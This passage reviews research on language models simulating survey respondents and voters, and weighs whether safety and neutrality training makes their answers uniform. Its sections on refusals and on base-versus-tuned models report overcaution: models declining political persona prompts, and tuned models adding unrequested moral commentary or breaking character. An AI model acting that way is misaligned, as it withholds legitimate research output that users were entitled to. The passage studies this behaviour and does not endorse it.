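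On foreign policy, a model could also receive zero weight by making sensible guesses. If age, race and party registration hardly predict what a person thinks the United States should do about Gaza, a model that gives its best guess for each persona will give nearly everyone the same answer. It is unclear how far this applies, because researchers disagree about how partisan foreign policy is. Ye and Yoganarasimhan describe Ukraine and Gaza as highly polarized, whereas *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) classes foreign policy and climate change among the less polarized subjects. The human answers in the CES could settle the question for these items.

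This can't explain the result for the presidential vote, which party predicts extremely well. Simulated respondents registered as Democrats should have voted differently from those registered as Republicans, even though registration predicts votes less well than party identification and many states don't register voters by party.

A weight of zero does not show which answer Gemini kept giving. Caution would be a natural explanation if the answer was "other" or "prefer not to say", but training not to take sides would be a strange explanation if Gemini named the same candidate for everyone.

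### Party as a shortcut to the vote

Most studies of simulated voters find that models rely on party too much. In the founding study, GPT-3 was far better at predicting the votes of strong partisans than those of independents. When the prompt includes a persona's party, it nearly determines the model's predicted vote, and that prediction is usually right for Americans. *Representation Bias in Political Sample Simulations with Large Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-3.5-Turbo simulated American voters better than German ones. It attributes the high American accuracy to the party and ideology data in the prompts and to voters' loyalty to their party.

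Germany is a harder test because it has six main parties and more voters who switch between them. *Vox Populi, Vox AI?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz, 2024), the most detailed study of German voters, used GPT-3.5 to predict the 2017 votes of 1,905 people from the German Longitudinal Election Study. Each person's persona included demographics, party identification and its strength, left-right position, and views on immigration and income inequality. The researchers prompted the model in German and collected five answers for each persona.

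On average, only 46% of GPT-3.5's predictions matched the vote the person had reported. The model predicted too many votes for the Greens and the Left, and too few for the Free Democrats (FDP), a pro-business party, and the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD). This seems to be because it relied heavily on party identification. When a persona identified with a party, the model generally predicted a vote for that party. But only half of the people who voted for the FDP, the AfD or a small party identified with the party they chose, so predicting votes from identification alone would miss the other half. The model's predictions were also less accurate for personas with no party identification.

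GPT-3.5 made surprisingly little use of the rest of the profile. In the real data, people who wanted to limit immigration were less likely to vote Green and more likely to vote AfD, the party many of them chose. The model reproduced the first relationship but not the second.

A conventional statistical model fitted to the survey, using the same facts about each person, did better than GPT-3.5 for every party, especially the FDP and the AfD. For each of these two parties, GPT-3.5 had an F1 score of around 0.3 and the statistical model more than 0.5. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a party's voters that a model identifies with the share of its predictions for that party that are correct. The statistical model had the advantage of being trained on people's reported votes, but its better results show that the profiles contained useful information that GPT-3.5 did not use.

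The German study also has some evidence on refusals. Initially, 1,427 of the 9,525 answers (15%) named no vote choice, but after the team repeated those requests up to twice, only 87 (less than 1%) still named none. Some of the initial failures may have been refusals, but a model that consistently avoided party politics would have kept refusing. GPT-3.5 had already been through instruction and preference tuning, so its result can't show whether tuning made it rely on party. *Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space* (2025) is more relevant to that question because it includes both base and aligned models of German voters.

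Newer models and a larger sample did not solve the problem in the 2024 European Parliament elections. In *United in Diversity?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2024) gave three models background information on 26,000 eligible voters. The predictions largely failed, and their accuracy varied by country and language. The predictions also depended on detailed information about each person's attitudes, which a pollster would normally need a survey to obtain.

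Models have similar trouble with politicians who defect from their party. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), models playing members of the parliament struggled to predict when members of centrist parties would vote against their own group. Political groups publish their positions, so the party line is easy to learn, but predicting a defection requires information about the individual or the bill beyond party membership.

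### Leaving party out, and predicting who stays at home

A model can sometimes produce a realistic election result without knowing anyone's party. Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, simulated the 2021 Czech parliamentary election with profiles of 3,880 survey respondents. Each profile contained ten facts, such as age, region, income and interest in politics, but not party or ideology. Four OpenAI models estimated the probability that the person voted and, if so, the probability of each party. Neruda and colleagues then gave each party a fraction of every persona's vote:

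fraction for a party = P(party, if the person voted) × P(the person voted).

They added up these fractions and rescaled them so that the party shares summed to 100%. The resulting shares were close to the official result. Like random draws, this method preserves minority choices. But the models' training text extends past 2021, so they may have partly memorized the result. Accurate national shares are also weak evidence that the models predicted individual people's votes correctly.

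In the same study, GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model, gave 61.37% of the personas zero chance of having voted, so its simulated result came entirely from the other 39%. The two larger models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, gave no persona a zero chance. The models all come from the same developer, so a difference this large suggests that capability matters here, perhaps more than any policy on political content.

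GPT-3.5 also predicted too many non-voters in the German study, partly because it wrongly treated 73 respondents as ineligible. However, simulated respondents seem too engaged when asked about their interest in politics. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that 33.2% of the people in its survey were "quite interested" in politics, compared with 79.7% of Gemini's simulated respondents and 88.6% of GPT-5-mini's. Both models came close to giving the same answer for every persona, on a question that does not ask respondents to take a side.

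The study can't show whether later training caused this. Neutrality training would not obviously make every simulated respondent interested in politics, but preference tuning might, if raters like engaged and public-spirited answers. Whatever the cause, it is hard to represent nonvoters with a sample that has so few uninterested people.

### Two tests on the 2026 midterms

A study of a past election can't fully separate prediction from memory of the results. The 2026 midterms let researchers test simulated voters before the results existed.

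Verasight simulated 14 competitive Senate races with OpenAI's GPT-6-sol. For each state, it drew 1,000 personas from a population model that it had calibrated to the 2024 election result and to Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. GPT-6-sol then estimated the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. Verasight froze the forecasts five weeks before election day. It later compared both the forecasts and the polling averages from that date with preliminary returns.

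| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The first two rows make it possible to separate a lean that affects all races from errors that differ between them:

(typical error)² = (average lean)² + (error around that lean)².

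Correcting for the average lean in both methods would leave an error of √(8.3² − 5.7²), or about 6.0 points, for the simulated voters and about 5.1 points for the polls. With only 14 races, this difference could easily be chance, as could the polls' one extra correct prediction of a winner.

The simulated voters varied considerably. They matched the direction of most differences between demographic groups in the CNN Voter Poll, a large survey of real voters (a correlation of 0.79), but understated the size of those differences. Their errors were largest for young voters, independents who lean to neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024. As in Germany, the model did worst when a persona had no firm party allegiance to guide its answers.

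The other test overestimated the Democrats' lead. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated voters more lifelike by giving them biographies, memories of major events and, for some, recent news. The model answered the turnout and vote questions in stages that imitate how people are thought to answer surveys. From one week of simulated interviews, the team estimated a Democratic lead of 18.7 points in the national House vote, compared with 8.7 points in the polling average.

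The richer personas favoured the Democrats more than personas with demographics alone. Jonaitis and colleagues consider this an improvement because the polls also favoured the Democrats, but the final estimate overshot the polls by 10 points. Personas that read the news gave the Democrats a larger lead than those that didn't, though this difference is quite uncertain. The benchmark is also uncertain because it is a polling average, not the election result. If House polls understated the Democrats by as much as the Senate polls did, the simulation would still have been about 6 points too favourable to them.

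These two errors in opposite directions are hard to explain if safety or neutrality training gives simulated voters a fixed political lean. The personas may matter more. Verasight tied its sample to the 2024 election, which Donald Trump won, so its simulated voters may have kept their 2024 loyalties in a year when many real voters moved towards the Democrats. Jonaitis and colleagues added news and memories, which seem to have moved their simulated voters the other way. The two teams forecast different contests and used different benchmarks, so this is only a plausible reading.

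### Ukraine, Gaza and China

There is much less evidence on individual foreign policy questions than on voting. For Ukraine and Gaza, it comes mainly from the single Gemini experiment. The format of the Gaza question may have contributed to that result. It combined nine items into one question about what the United States should do, and Verasight found that when a question allowed several answers, there were many options GPT-5.2 never picked, even on subjects unrelated to war. A separate question for each policy might have produced more varied answers.

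*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026), a broader study, suggests that near-constant answers also occur outside foreign policy. The researchers took 84 questions from the 2022 CES, on subjects including health care, taxes and foreign relations. They divided the public into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender, and asked GPT-4o-mini to answer each question 20 times as a member of each group. In many cases, all 20 answers were the same. Because the answers were uniform within an ideological group, this resembles the party-line pattern more than Gemini's identical answers for everyone.

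When Gong and colleagues instead asked the model for the percentage of the group that would choose each option, most of the lost variety came back. The standard deviation was 0.423 too low on average with individual answers and 0.042 too high with percentages. GPT-4o-mini could evidently describe disagreement on these questions, including those on foreign relations, and roughly estimate how much there was. This counts against the idea that safety training makes the whole subject off limits. Safety training could still make a model less likely to give an unusual opinion when it plays a single respondent, even if the model will describe such opinions in other people.

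On China, models do distinguish between the parties. *Debiasing International Attitudes* (2025) compared simulated American attitudes to China with a 2023 Gallup poll. GPT-4o put simulated Democrats and Republicans in the right order, and did the same for groups by education and gender. The smaller Qwen3-14B got the order of the party groups only partly right. GPT-4o therefore didn't give everyone the same answers, but getting the order right is a weak test of spread, because a one-point gap between the parties and a 50-point gap would both count as correct.

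Models also adapt to the politics of the person they are talking to. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave ten models questions on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, sometimes with a short biography of the user. When the biography said the user was liberal, every model with enough data shifted its answers in the liberal direction, and a conservative biography shifted them the other way. The models answered as themselves, not as simulated survey respondents. But if neutrality training had made their answers on contested topics constant, a line about the user's ideology should not have changed them.

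### Taiwan's question about independence

The most informative question on an international dispute comes from Taiwan. Ku and colleagues used a telephone survey of 1,206 people that followed the January 2024 presidential and legislative elections. One question asked people to place themselves on a scale from 0 (independence) to 10 (unification with China). This is the main dividing line in Taiwanese politics, and a cautious model would probably have more reason to hedge on it than on almost any other question.

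Ku and colleagues gave each model five demographic facts about a person, including party identification, and the person's answers to 28 questions. They then asked the model to predict the person's answers to 14 others. The 28 included at least one question related to each predicted question. For the independence scale, there were three: whether the person identified as Taiwanese or Chinese, how quickly they wanted unification, and how quickly they wanted independence. Depending on the predicted question, between 593 and 610 people had enough valid answers to be included.

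The three models were OpenAI's gpt-oss (120 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen3.5 (27 billion) and Google's Gemma 3 (27 billion). For comparison, Ku and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on about 960 respondents at a time and tested it on the rest. The table shows accuracy on five of the questions, measured as the share of predictions that exactly matched respondents' answers. The language model figures are averages across the three models.

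| Question | Accuracy, language models | Accuracy, random forest | Variance ratio, gpt-oss | Variance ratio, Qwen3.5 | Variance ratio, Gemma 3 | Variance ratio, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence or unification | 23.3% | 56.1% | 1.24 | 1.12 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Like or dislike the governing party | 29.5% | 40.8% | 0.96 | 1.09 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Government's handling of COVID-19 | 62.7% | 65.8% | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
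| Government wastes tax money | 58.4% | 63.3% | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| A strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections | 46.6% | 50.6% | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

On independence, the language models were 33 percentage points less accurate than the random forest, the widest gap on any subject in the study. gpt-oss and Qwen3.5 were inaccurate even though their answers varied more than people's did. The standard deviation was 2.36 scale points for people and about 2.9 for gpt-oss.

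Hedging does not explain this well. A model that hedged would place most people near 5, and its variance ratio would fall well below 1. The random forest matched 56% of answers exactly, which suggests that real answers are concentrated, since that accuracy would be hard to reach if people were scattered over all 11 points. If many Taiwanese do place themselves in the middle, gpt-oss and Qwen3.5 probably lost accuracy by placing too many of them towards one side or the other.

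Gemma 3's answers look slightly more like hedging. They were less spread out than the human ones, and only 12.0% were right, barely above the 9% expected from picking one of the 11 points at random. But with a variance ratio of 0.82, they still varied widely.

Ku and colleagues are undecided. They write that the independence question probably triggers safety-related hedging, but later call this explanation secondary and tentative, partly because removing the models' safety training had mixed effects. They prefer the explanation that the scale is hard to predict because it mixes several attitudes. The random forest's success makes that hard to accept as it stands. The random forest had hundreds of examples of how Taiwanese with particular views place themselves on this scale, which the language models lacked. Someone who feels Taiwanese and opposes rapid unification might choose 2 or 5, and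 a model with no examples has to guess which.

Answers were most compressed on whether it would be good to have a strong leader who doesn't have to bother with parliament or elections, a question unrelated to China. The random forest, which has no safety training, compressed these answers even more than the language models did, with a variance ratio of 0.20. The 28 earlier answers apparently reveal little about who favours a strong leader, and any method that guesses from weak clues will tend to guess the same thing for most people. The safety explanation seems more natural here, since a model trained to be responsible might hesitate to have anyone endorse authoritarian rule. Safety training could therefore have added to the effect in the language models, but the low ratios alone are no evidence that it did.

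The prompt included the population shares for every question, which may also partly explain the spread of the models' answers. If the prompt states that a fifth of the public holds a minority view, a model may be more likely to assign that view to some respondents. A researcher asking a new question wouldn't have those figures, so the variance ratios from Taiwan are probably higher than an ordinary silicon sample would produce.

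## How training for safety and neutrality could flatten simulated answers

Several of the studies above mention safety training as a possible cause of uniform answers, usually in a sentence or two and without working out how it would affect the data. On this explanation, developers train models to refuse, hedge or stay neutral on political topics, and the models still do this when they play a survey respondent. This predicts, testably, that the same model without that training would give more varied answers to the same prompts.

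Developers' own documents strongly indicate that they train models for neutrality. But those documents mainly cover opinions that a model presents as its own, and they generally allow it to voice other people's. If the neutrality carries over to simulated respondents anyway, it should make the parties' answers more alike, but most comparisons with real surveys found the simulated answers too far apart.

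### What developers train for

OpenAI tests ChatGPT for political bias with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from several political angles, and has another model grade the replies. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) lists five faults that the grader penalizes as bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side when the user hasn't asked for that, and refusing to discuss a political question without good reason. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, and that political refusals were rare.

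OpenAI's wider rules are in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as a formal framework for model behaviour. Objectivity is the default, but OpenAI lets users and developers override most of the guidelines. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists a rule about assuming an objective point of view next to one about presenting perspectives from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion.

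Anthropic is more open about the training itself. It rewards its model Claude for replies that fit a set of character traits written in the first person, several of which concern politics. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), one trait it has used is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Another is to discuss abortion, gun control or immigration without offering a personal opinion. According to a footnote, customers who use Claude through its programming interface, as most researchers do, may configure it to reflect their own values.

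Such customers also avoid the Claude.ai website's instructions to be neutral. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) explains that these instructions are included in every conversation on the site. A researcher who pasted personas into the website would get both the neutrality training and the instructions.

Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's statement of how Claude should behave, Claude should by default show "professional reticence" about its own views on hot-button issues. But Anthropic distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides know are not the speaker's own view. Role-play is performative, so Claude could simulate a Republican who opposes abortion without breaking any rule. Anthropic also treats deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy, as a failure of honesty. The closest thing to a restriction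 on role-play is a warning against playing a controversial figure in a hurtful way, which could matter for questions about racial or religious groups.

### Neutrality as a condition of government contracts

The US government now requires neutrality in the language models it buys. President Trump signed an executive order on this in July 2025, and a December memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), explains how agencies should apply it. New federal contracts for language models must include terms on truthfulness and "ideological neutrality", and an agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum exempts national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply it there too. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

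Other agencies have since added their own rules. The General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, issued an AI contract policy ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The contract language took effect on October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had objected to parts of an earlier draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Also in October, the Pentagon sent its own buyers guidance on neutrality (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

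These rules give developers a commercial reason to train for neutrality, but OMB's version shouldn't affect simulated respondents. It bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user prompts them or can readily see them, and a persona prompt asks for such judgments. The rules' effect on training is also uncertain. Hickok (2026) criticizes OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves. Researchers found too little spread among ChatGPT's simulated partisans in 2023, two years before the order, so the order can't be the original cause.

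### Three routes to flat answers

None of these policies requires a model to flatten simulated survey answers, but a model doesn't always learn the rule its developer wrote. A model rewarded for thousands of balanced replies about abortion may learn to withhold its own opinion, or to be balanced whenever abortion comes up, even in character. The published scores can't show which of these a model learned, because both companies grade replies to users, not the survey answers of personas.

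If the habit spreads, it could lead simulated respondents to refuse to answer, give neutral answers or lean towards socially approved ones. The earlier hypothetical survey, in which 80% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a policy, shows how the results would differ between the three.

**Refusal** leaves missing answers. Suppose a sample is split evenly between Democrats and Republicans, and a model declines to answer for half the Republicans but otherwise answers as the real people would. A quarter of the sample goes missing, and measured support for a policy rises from 55% to 63% because Democrats now make up two thirds of those who answer. But the remaining members of each party still disagree with one another as much as real ones do. Refusal would make the answers uniform only if it depended on what the answer would be. If the model declined for every persona who would oppose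 the policy, all the remaining answers would support it, and 45% of the sample would be missing.

Researchers should notice the large gap that refusals leave in the simulated answers, but they will miss it if they rescale the probabilities of the listed options to sum to 1.

**Neutrality** moves personas of both parties to the middle option. If a share *k* of each party moves there and the rest answer normally, then

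simulated gap between the parties = (1 − *k*) × real gap.

The gap can therefore only shrink. But many partisan questions have no middle option. On a yes-or-no question, a model that favoured neither side would give each answer a probability of 50%. Randomly drawn answers would then split about evenly within each party, which is the most disagreement such a question allows, instead of being nearly constant.

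**Social approval** moves all simulated respondents towards the same answer. Raters may prefer replies that sound tolerant, responsible or well informed, and a model trained on their choices may give such replies even when simulating someone who wouldn't. Suppose the approved answer is to support the policy, and the model turns a share *k* of each party's opponents into supporters. Support in a party then rises from *p* to *p* + *k*(1 − *p*). The error, *k*(1 − *p*), is largest in the party that agrees least with the approved answer. If *k* is one half, support rises from 80% to 90% among Democrats and from 30% to 65% among Republicans.

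The socially approved answer is probably the more liberal one on most partisan questions. In *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, Peng and colleagues put survey questions to 43 models without personas and found that most leaned centre-left or left. If models favour approved answers, their errors should be larger for conservative personas. The evidence is mixed, since errors were larger for Republicans among Pew's digital twins but larger for Democrats in Verasight's June sample. Safety tuning is also only part of why models would favour approved answers, because raters can reward agreeable answers on subjects that no developer considers sensitive.

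The table compares a half-strength version of each route with Model B from the worked example, in which all members of each party take their party's side. Support counts as 1, opposition as 0 and the middle option as 0.5.

| | Democrats' average | Republicans' average | Gap between parties | Share of variance that party explains | Missing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 25% | none |
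| Refusal for half of Republicans | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 24% | 25% |
| Middle option for half of everyone | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 13% | none |
| Approved answer for half of opponents | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 9% | none |
| Model B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 100% | none |

### Why none of the routes leads to Model B

Model B's figure is 20 points higher than the real respondents' for Democrats and 30 points lower for Republicans. Neutrality moves the parties' answers towards each other, while social approval moves both in the same direction, with a larger shift for the party further from the approved answer. At full strength, either one removes the gap between the parties.

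Refusal could widen the gap in one case, if the model declined to voice dissent from each party's line. It would have to refuse to express opposition to the policy as a Democrat but agree to do so as a Republican. A model trained to avoid harmful or controversial opinions has no obvious reason to do this, because the opinion is the same in both cases.

Real models look much more like Model B. Bang and colleagues found the simulated parties too far apart in every test, whereas all three routes would push them closer together.

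Defenders of the safety explanation have two possible replies. One is that safety training does narrow the gap between the parties' simulated answers, but something stronger widens it, so the gap would be even larger without the training. A comparison with human answers can't rule this out, so comparisons of the same model before and after tuning matter.

The other reply is that neutrality training may itself push simulated respondents toward the party line. Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognize and support. The easiest way to do that is to give the standard Democratic position and the standard Republican one, and a Republican who favours stricter gun laws fits neither. A model that applied this habit too widely would give every simulated partisan their party's standard views. It would also do well in Anthropic's evaluation, which compares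 how a model handles matching requests from opposite sides. This is speculation, but it is the only version of the explanation that leads naturally to Model B. It attributes the problem to the effort to represent both sides, rather than to reluctance to take a side.

### How often models decline to answer

Refusal is the easiest of the routes to check because refusals can be counted. The most detailed recent evidence comes from Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*. They repeated four experiments on motivated reasoning, the tendency to reason towards a conclusion one already wants. The original participants read about subjects such as fracking, oil drilling, tax cuts or the DREAM Act, a bill on immigrants who arrived as children, and then rated their support. The experiments varied the arguments, party endorsements and instructions, for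 a total of 73 conditions. The team queried each of ten models at least 44 times per condition.

Pate and colleagues dropped a model from an experiment if more than 10% of its answers were missing in any one condition. This rule removed 18 of the 40 combinations of model and experiment. It excluded Claude Haiku 4.5 from all four experiments, and only GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B stayed in all four. But the 18 exclusions overstate how often models declined to answer, because five missing answers out of 44 in a single condition were enough to exclude a model.

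The pattern of missing answers doesn't suggest that the models avoided political subjects as such. In the experiment on drilling and the DREAM Act, six models declined unusually often in the control conditions, which gave no arguments or party positions. They answered more readily when the prompt supplied arguments about the same bill. Some answered that, as AIs, they had no opinions on such issues. This is the reticence about personal views that developers describe, and it seems to weaken when the prompt gives a model material to judge. Claude 3 Haiku also often declined to rate carbon nanotubes, a largely nonpartisan subject.

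When Pate and colleagues asked five of the models to give their reasons before the final answer, excluded combinations fell from 7 of 20 to 3 of 20. But GPT-4o mini got worse in one condition, with 18 of 47 answers missing when it rated the DREAM Act without any information. Some of the other exclusions may not have been refusals. The models that reason at length before answering accounted for 11 of the 18 original exclusions, and in early tests they often gave no answer because the limit on output length was too low. The team doubled the limit, but some replies may still have been cut off.

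Pate and colleagues conclude that models may be usable as stand-ins for people only in certain settings, such as uncontroversial topics. For silicon samples, this conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the models answered without personas in nearly all of the tests. The team gave them personas in only one experiment, on fracking and nanotubes. In that experiment, nearly all of the answers given without personas supported both technologies in every condition. Support for fracking is the more conservative position in the United States, so a model's default answers can be almost constant without being liberal.

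Models also decline some political requests in ordinary use. In its 2025 evaluation, which included requests for essays, stories and jokes as well as opinions, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of requests, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5%, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 9%, and xAI's Grok 4 refused almost none. Peng and colleagues prepared a second prompt in case any of their 43 models refused the first.

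Refusals seem easier to overcome when the model is given a persona. In the German election study, repeating the request left fewer than 1% of GPT-3.5's answers without a vote choice. A rate this low can't produce the near-constant answers found in comparisons with real surveys, even if every refusal came from the same side. Verasight had to work around GPT-5.2's guardrails, but those concerned the attitudes of minority groups, not the positions of either party.

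Future samples could run into a different kind of refusal. Influence operations use fake personas to sway public opinion. Anthropic reports that its latest models refused nearly every task in an April 2026 test of whether they could run such operations on their own. A request to simulate a thousand partisan voters is slightly similar, although a survey asks each voter only to pick an option, not to persuade anyone.

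## Comparisons of models before and after tuning

If later training flattens simulated answers, a base model should give more varied answers than its tuned version to the same questions. Developers of open models often release both versions, so researchers can compare them. Tuning reduced variety in several of these comparisons, in one case by half. But it also made models better at using a persona. In the one test that looked at party separately from other subjects, tuning made almost no difference to how readily simulated partisans gave their opinions.

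In this section, a tuned model is the released chat version, which has had instruction tuning and usually preference and safety tuning too. Only some of the studies give the model a persona. The others prompt it for its own view or that of an unspecified voter, so they measure its default opinion.

### Personas that dislike a group

*Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed comparison using personas. It covers six pairs of open models: two sizes each of Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3, plus Mistral AI's Mistral and Mixtral. Each prompt gave the persona a trait and an attitude towards a group, then left a sentence unfinished. For example, a prompt might introduce a Democrat who dislikes Republicans and end with "When asked my opinion on Republicans I reply". The traits covered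 gender, race or ethnicity, religion, sexuality and party, with favourite colour as a harmless control. GPT-4o classified the 5,400 answers and agreed with human coders about as well as they agreed with one another.

About 40% of the tuned models' answers contained moral commentary, compared with 1% of the base models' answers to the same prompt. One tuned model praised a persona for appreciating Asian people and then warned it about stereotypes. Two thirds of the tuned models' answers sounded like an assistant's with a simpler prompt, compared with almost a quarter when the prompt told the models not to editorialize or respond as an AI assistant. But refusals became more common. The base models refused 2% of the time, and the tuned models up to ten times as often.

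Even with that instruction, the tuned models stayed in character less often. Nearly 80% of the base models' answers matched the attitude in the prompt, compared with about 60% of the tuned models' answers. The gap was widest when the persona disliked the group. A third of the prompts called for dislike. About a third of the base models' answers were negative, but only 9% of the tuned models' answers were, so the tuned models expressed dislike for at most about a quarter of the prompts that called for it.

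This looks like an effect of safety tuning, but the same effect on party would make simulated Democrats and Republicans too friendly to each other, and in the feeling-thermometer experiment ChatGPT's simulated partisans were too hostile. The breakdown by subject helps to explain this, because on party, tuned and base models hardly differed in how often they gave an opinion or matched the persona's attitude. Some of the largest differences were on favourite colour, which no developer has reason to treat as sensitive. A tuned model may simply reply to a bare statement about liking orange instead of continuing the text, as the researcher wants.

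The result for party pools liking, disliking and neutral attitudes. Tuned models did slightly better than base models on the neutral ones, so the pooled result could hide a shortfall on dislike.

When Lyman and colleagues asked the same personas about cargo shorts, the gaps nearly vanished, and the tuned models were slightly *more* likely to give an opinion that matched the prompt. An opinion about shorts has nothing to do with a persona's religion or party, and earlier research had suggested that base models struggle with combinations of traits that don't usually go together, such as being a Republican and wanting stricter gun laws. If the result carries over to politics, tuning might help a model simulate dissenters, but only when the prompt specifies that they dissent, and most persona prompts don't.

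Each prompt dictated the attitude, so the experiment tests whether a model will express an assigned opinion, not how much simulated respondents disagree.

### Democrats and Republicans in four words

Lyman and colleagues compared the models with real people by reusing the word-list task from the founding study. They built a persona for each of 1,322 survey respondents from the respondent's ideology, party, socioeconomic status, age and gender, and had each model describe each party in four words.

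Both base and tuned models refused less than 0.1% of the time. The same tuned models had refused often in the first experiment, which covered closely related subjects, so refusals evidently depend heavily on the task and wording.

Tuned models were also easier to work with. Four of the six gave four words and stopped, while most base models kept writing. The larger Llama base model usually went on to describe the other party too. Lyman and colleagues kept only the first four words of each answer and dropped both versions of the smaller Gemma, which mostly produced a single word. The table compares the remaining five pairs with the human lists.

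| Feature of the word lists | Effect of tuning | Match with human lists |
|---|---|---|
| References to social groups | fewer | better |
| Clues to the writer's own party | more | better in four of five pairs |
| Tone | more positive, less negative | overcorrected |
| Extreme words | fewer | worse |
| Harsher words for Republicans than for Democrats | difference much smaller | worse |

The last row shows that real respondents and base models both used more negative and extreme words about Republicans than about Democrats. The tuned models treated the two parties more evenly, as one would expect from neutrality training.

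The second row matters more for silicon samples, and it is evidence against the safety explanation. GPT-4o could identify a persona's party from its word lists much more easily when a tuned model had written them. If tuning had made the models more neutral, simulated Democrats and Republicans should have been harder to tell apart. Tuning seems instead to have made the models follow the party instruction in the prompt more closely. This was an improvement in this task, since real partisans' lists are also easy to recognize. On a policy question where a sizeable minority of each party disagrees with the party's position, the same tendency could produce the party-line pattern.

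### Neutral when allowed, liberal when forced

Two other studies tested models' political opinions without individual personas, and their results seem at first to conflict. Tuning made models more neutral in one study but moved them from the political centre to the left in the other.

The evidence of neutrality comes from *Whose Side Are You On?*, a November 2026 study by Osman, Kutlu and colleagues. They collected 4,600 X posts by politicians from 23 countries and asked models for their own stance on each, with "support", "oppose", "neutral" and "not sure" as the options. For three pairs of untuned and tuned models, they compared the share of neutral answers.

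| Model | Neutral answers, base | Neutral answers, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1% | 16.2% |

This is the most direct sign of neutrality in any of the comparisons, and Osman and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models neutral may explain it. Still, roughly 80 to 90% of the tuned models' answers were not neutral. If simulated respondents were neutral just as often, with 11 to 22% of each party choosing the middle option, the gap between the parties in the earlier hypothetical survey would shrink from 50 points to between 39 and 44. That would distort the results, but respondents would still be far from all giving the same answer, and in most samples the gap is too wide rather than too narrow.

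The neutral answers were also inconsistent. Osman and colleagues put each question in five wordings, and Gemma's answers agreed across wordings 60.8% of the time before tuning and 49.5% after it. When they left out "neutral" and "not sure", the figures were almost the same (67.8% and 68.2%). The tuned Gemma apparently switched between neutral answers and taking a side as the wording changed, but the side it took was about as stable as before.

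In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025, since revised and extended), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues told models to pretend to be a US voter and answer "Support" or "Oppose" to policy questions from the 2022 and 2024 Cooperative Election Study. They offered no neutral option and did not specify the voter's party, age or state. Removing the instruction to pretend changed the answers about as little as rewording it did, so the results mostly reflect each model's default opinions.

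One study compared base and tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B by placing them on the same liberal-to-conservative scale as the survey's human respondents. Strong Democrats and strong Republicans are about 7 points apart on that scale. The base models were near the centre, except for Llama on the 2022 questions, where it was between weak and strong Democrats. All three tuned versions were near strong Democrats. Qwen moved the most, by 3.4 points on the 2022 questions and 3.0 on the 2024 questions, and Llama moved the least, by 1.0 and 1.6 points respectively.

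Tuning also made the models' opinions more uniform from one issue to the next. Aldahoul and colleagues scored each conservative answer as 1 and each liberal answer as −1, and calculated the variance of a respondent's answers across the questions. If *m* is the average answer, this variance is

variance = 1 − *m*².

The median voter's answers had a variance of about 0.79, equivalent to about 73% on one side and 27% on the other. Strong partisans averaged 0.61, or roughly 81% to 19%. The base models were at least as mixed as the median voter, and the tuned versions were about as consistent as strong partisans.

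This is variance within one respondent's opinions, so it doesn't measure how much respondents differ from one another. But it resembles another fault that Bang and colleagues found in silicon samples, where almost every simulated person answered as an ideologue. If tuning trains a model to express consistent views, the personas it simulates might be more consistent too.

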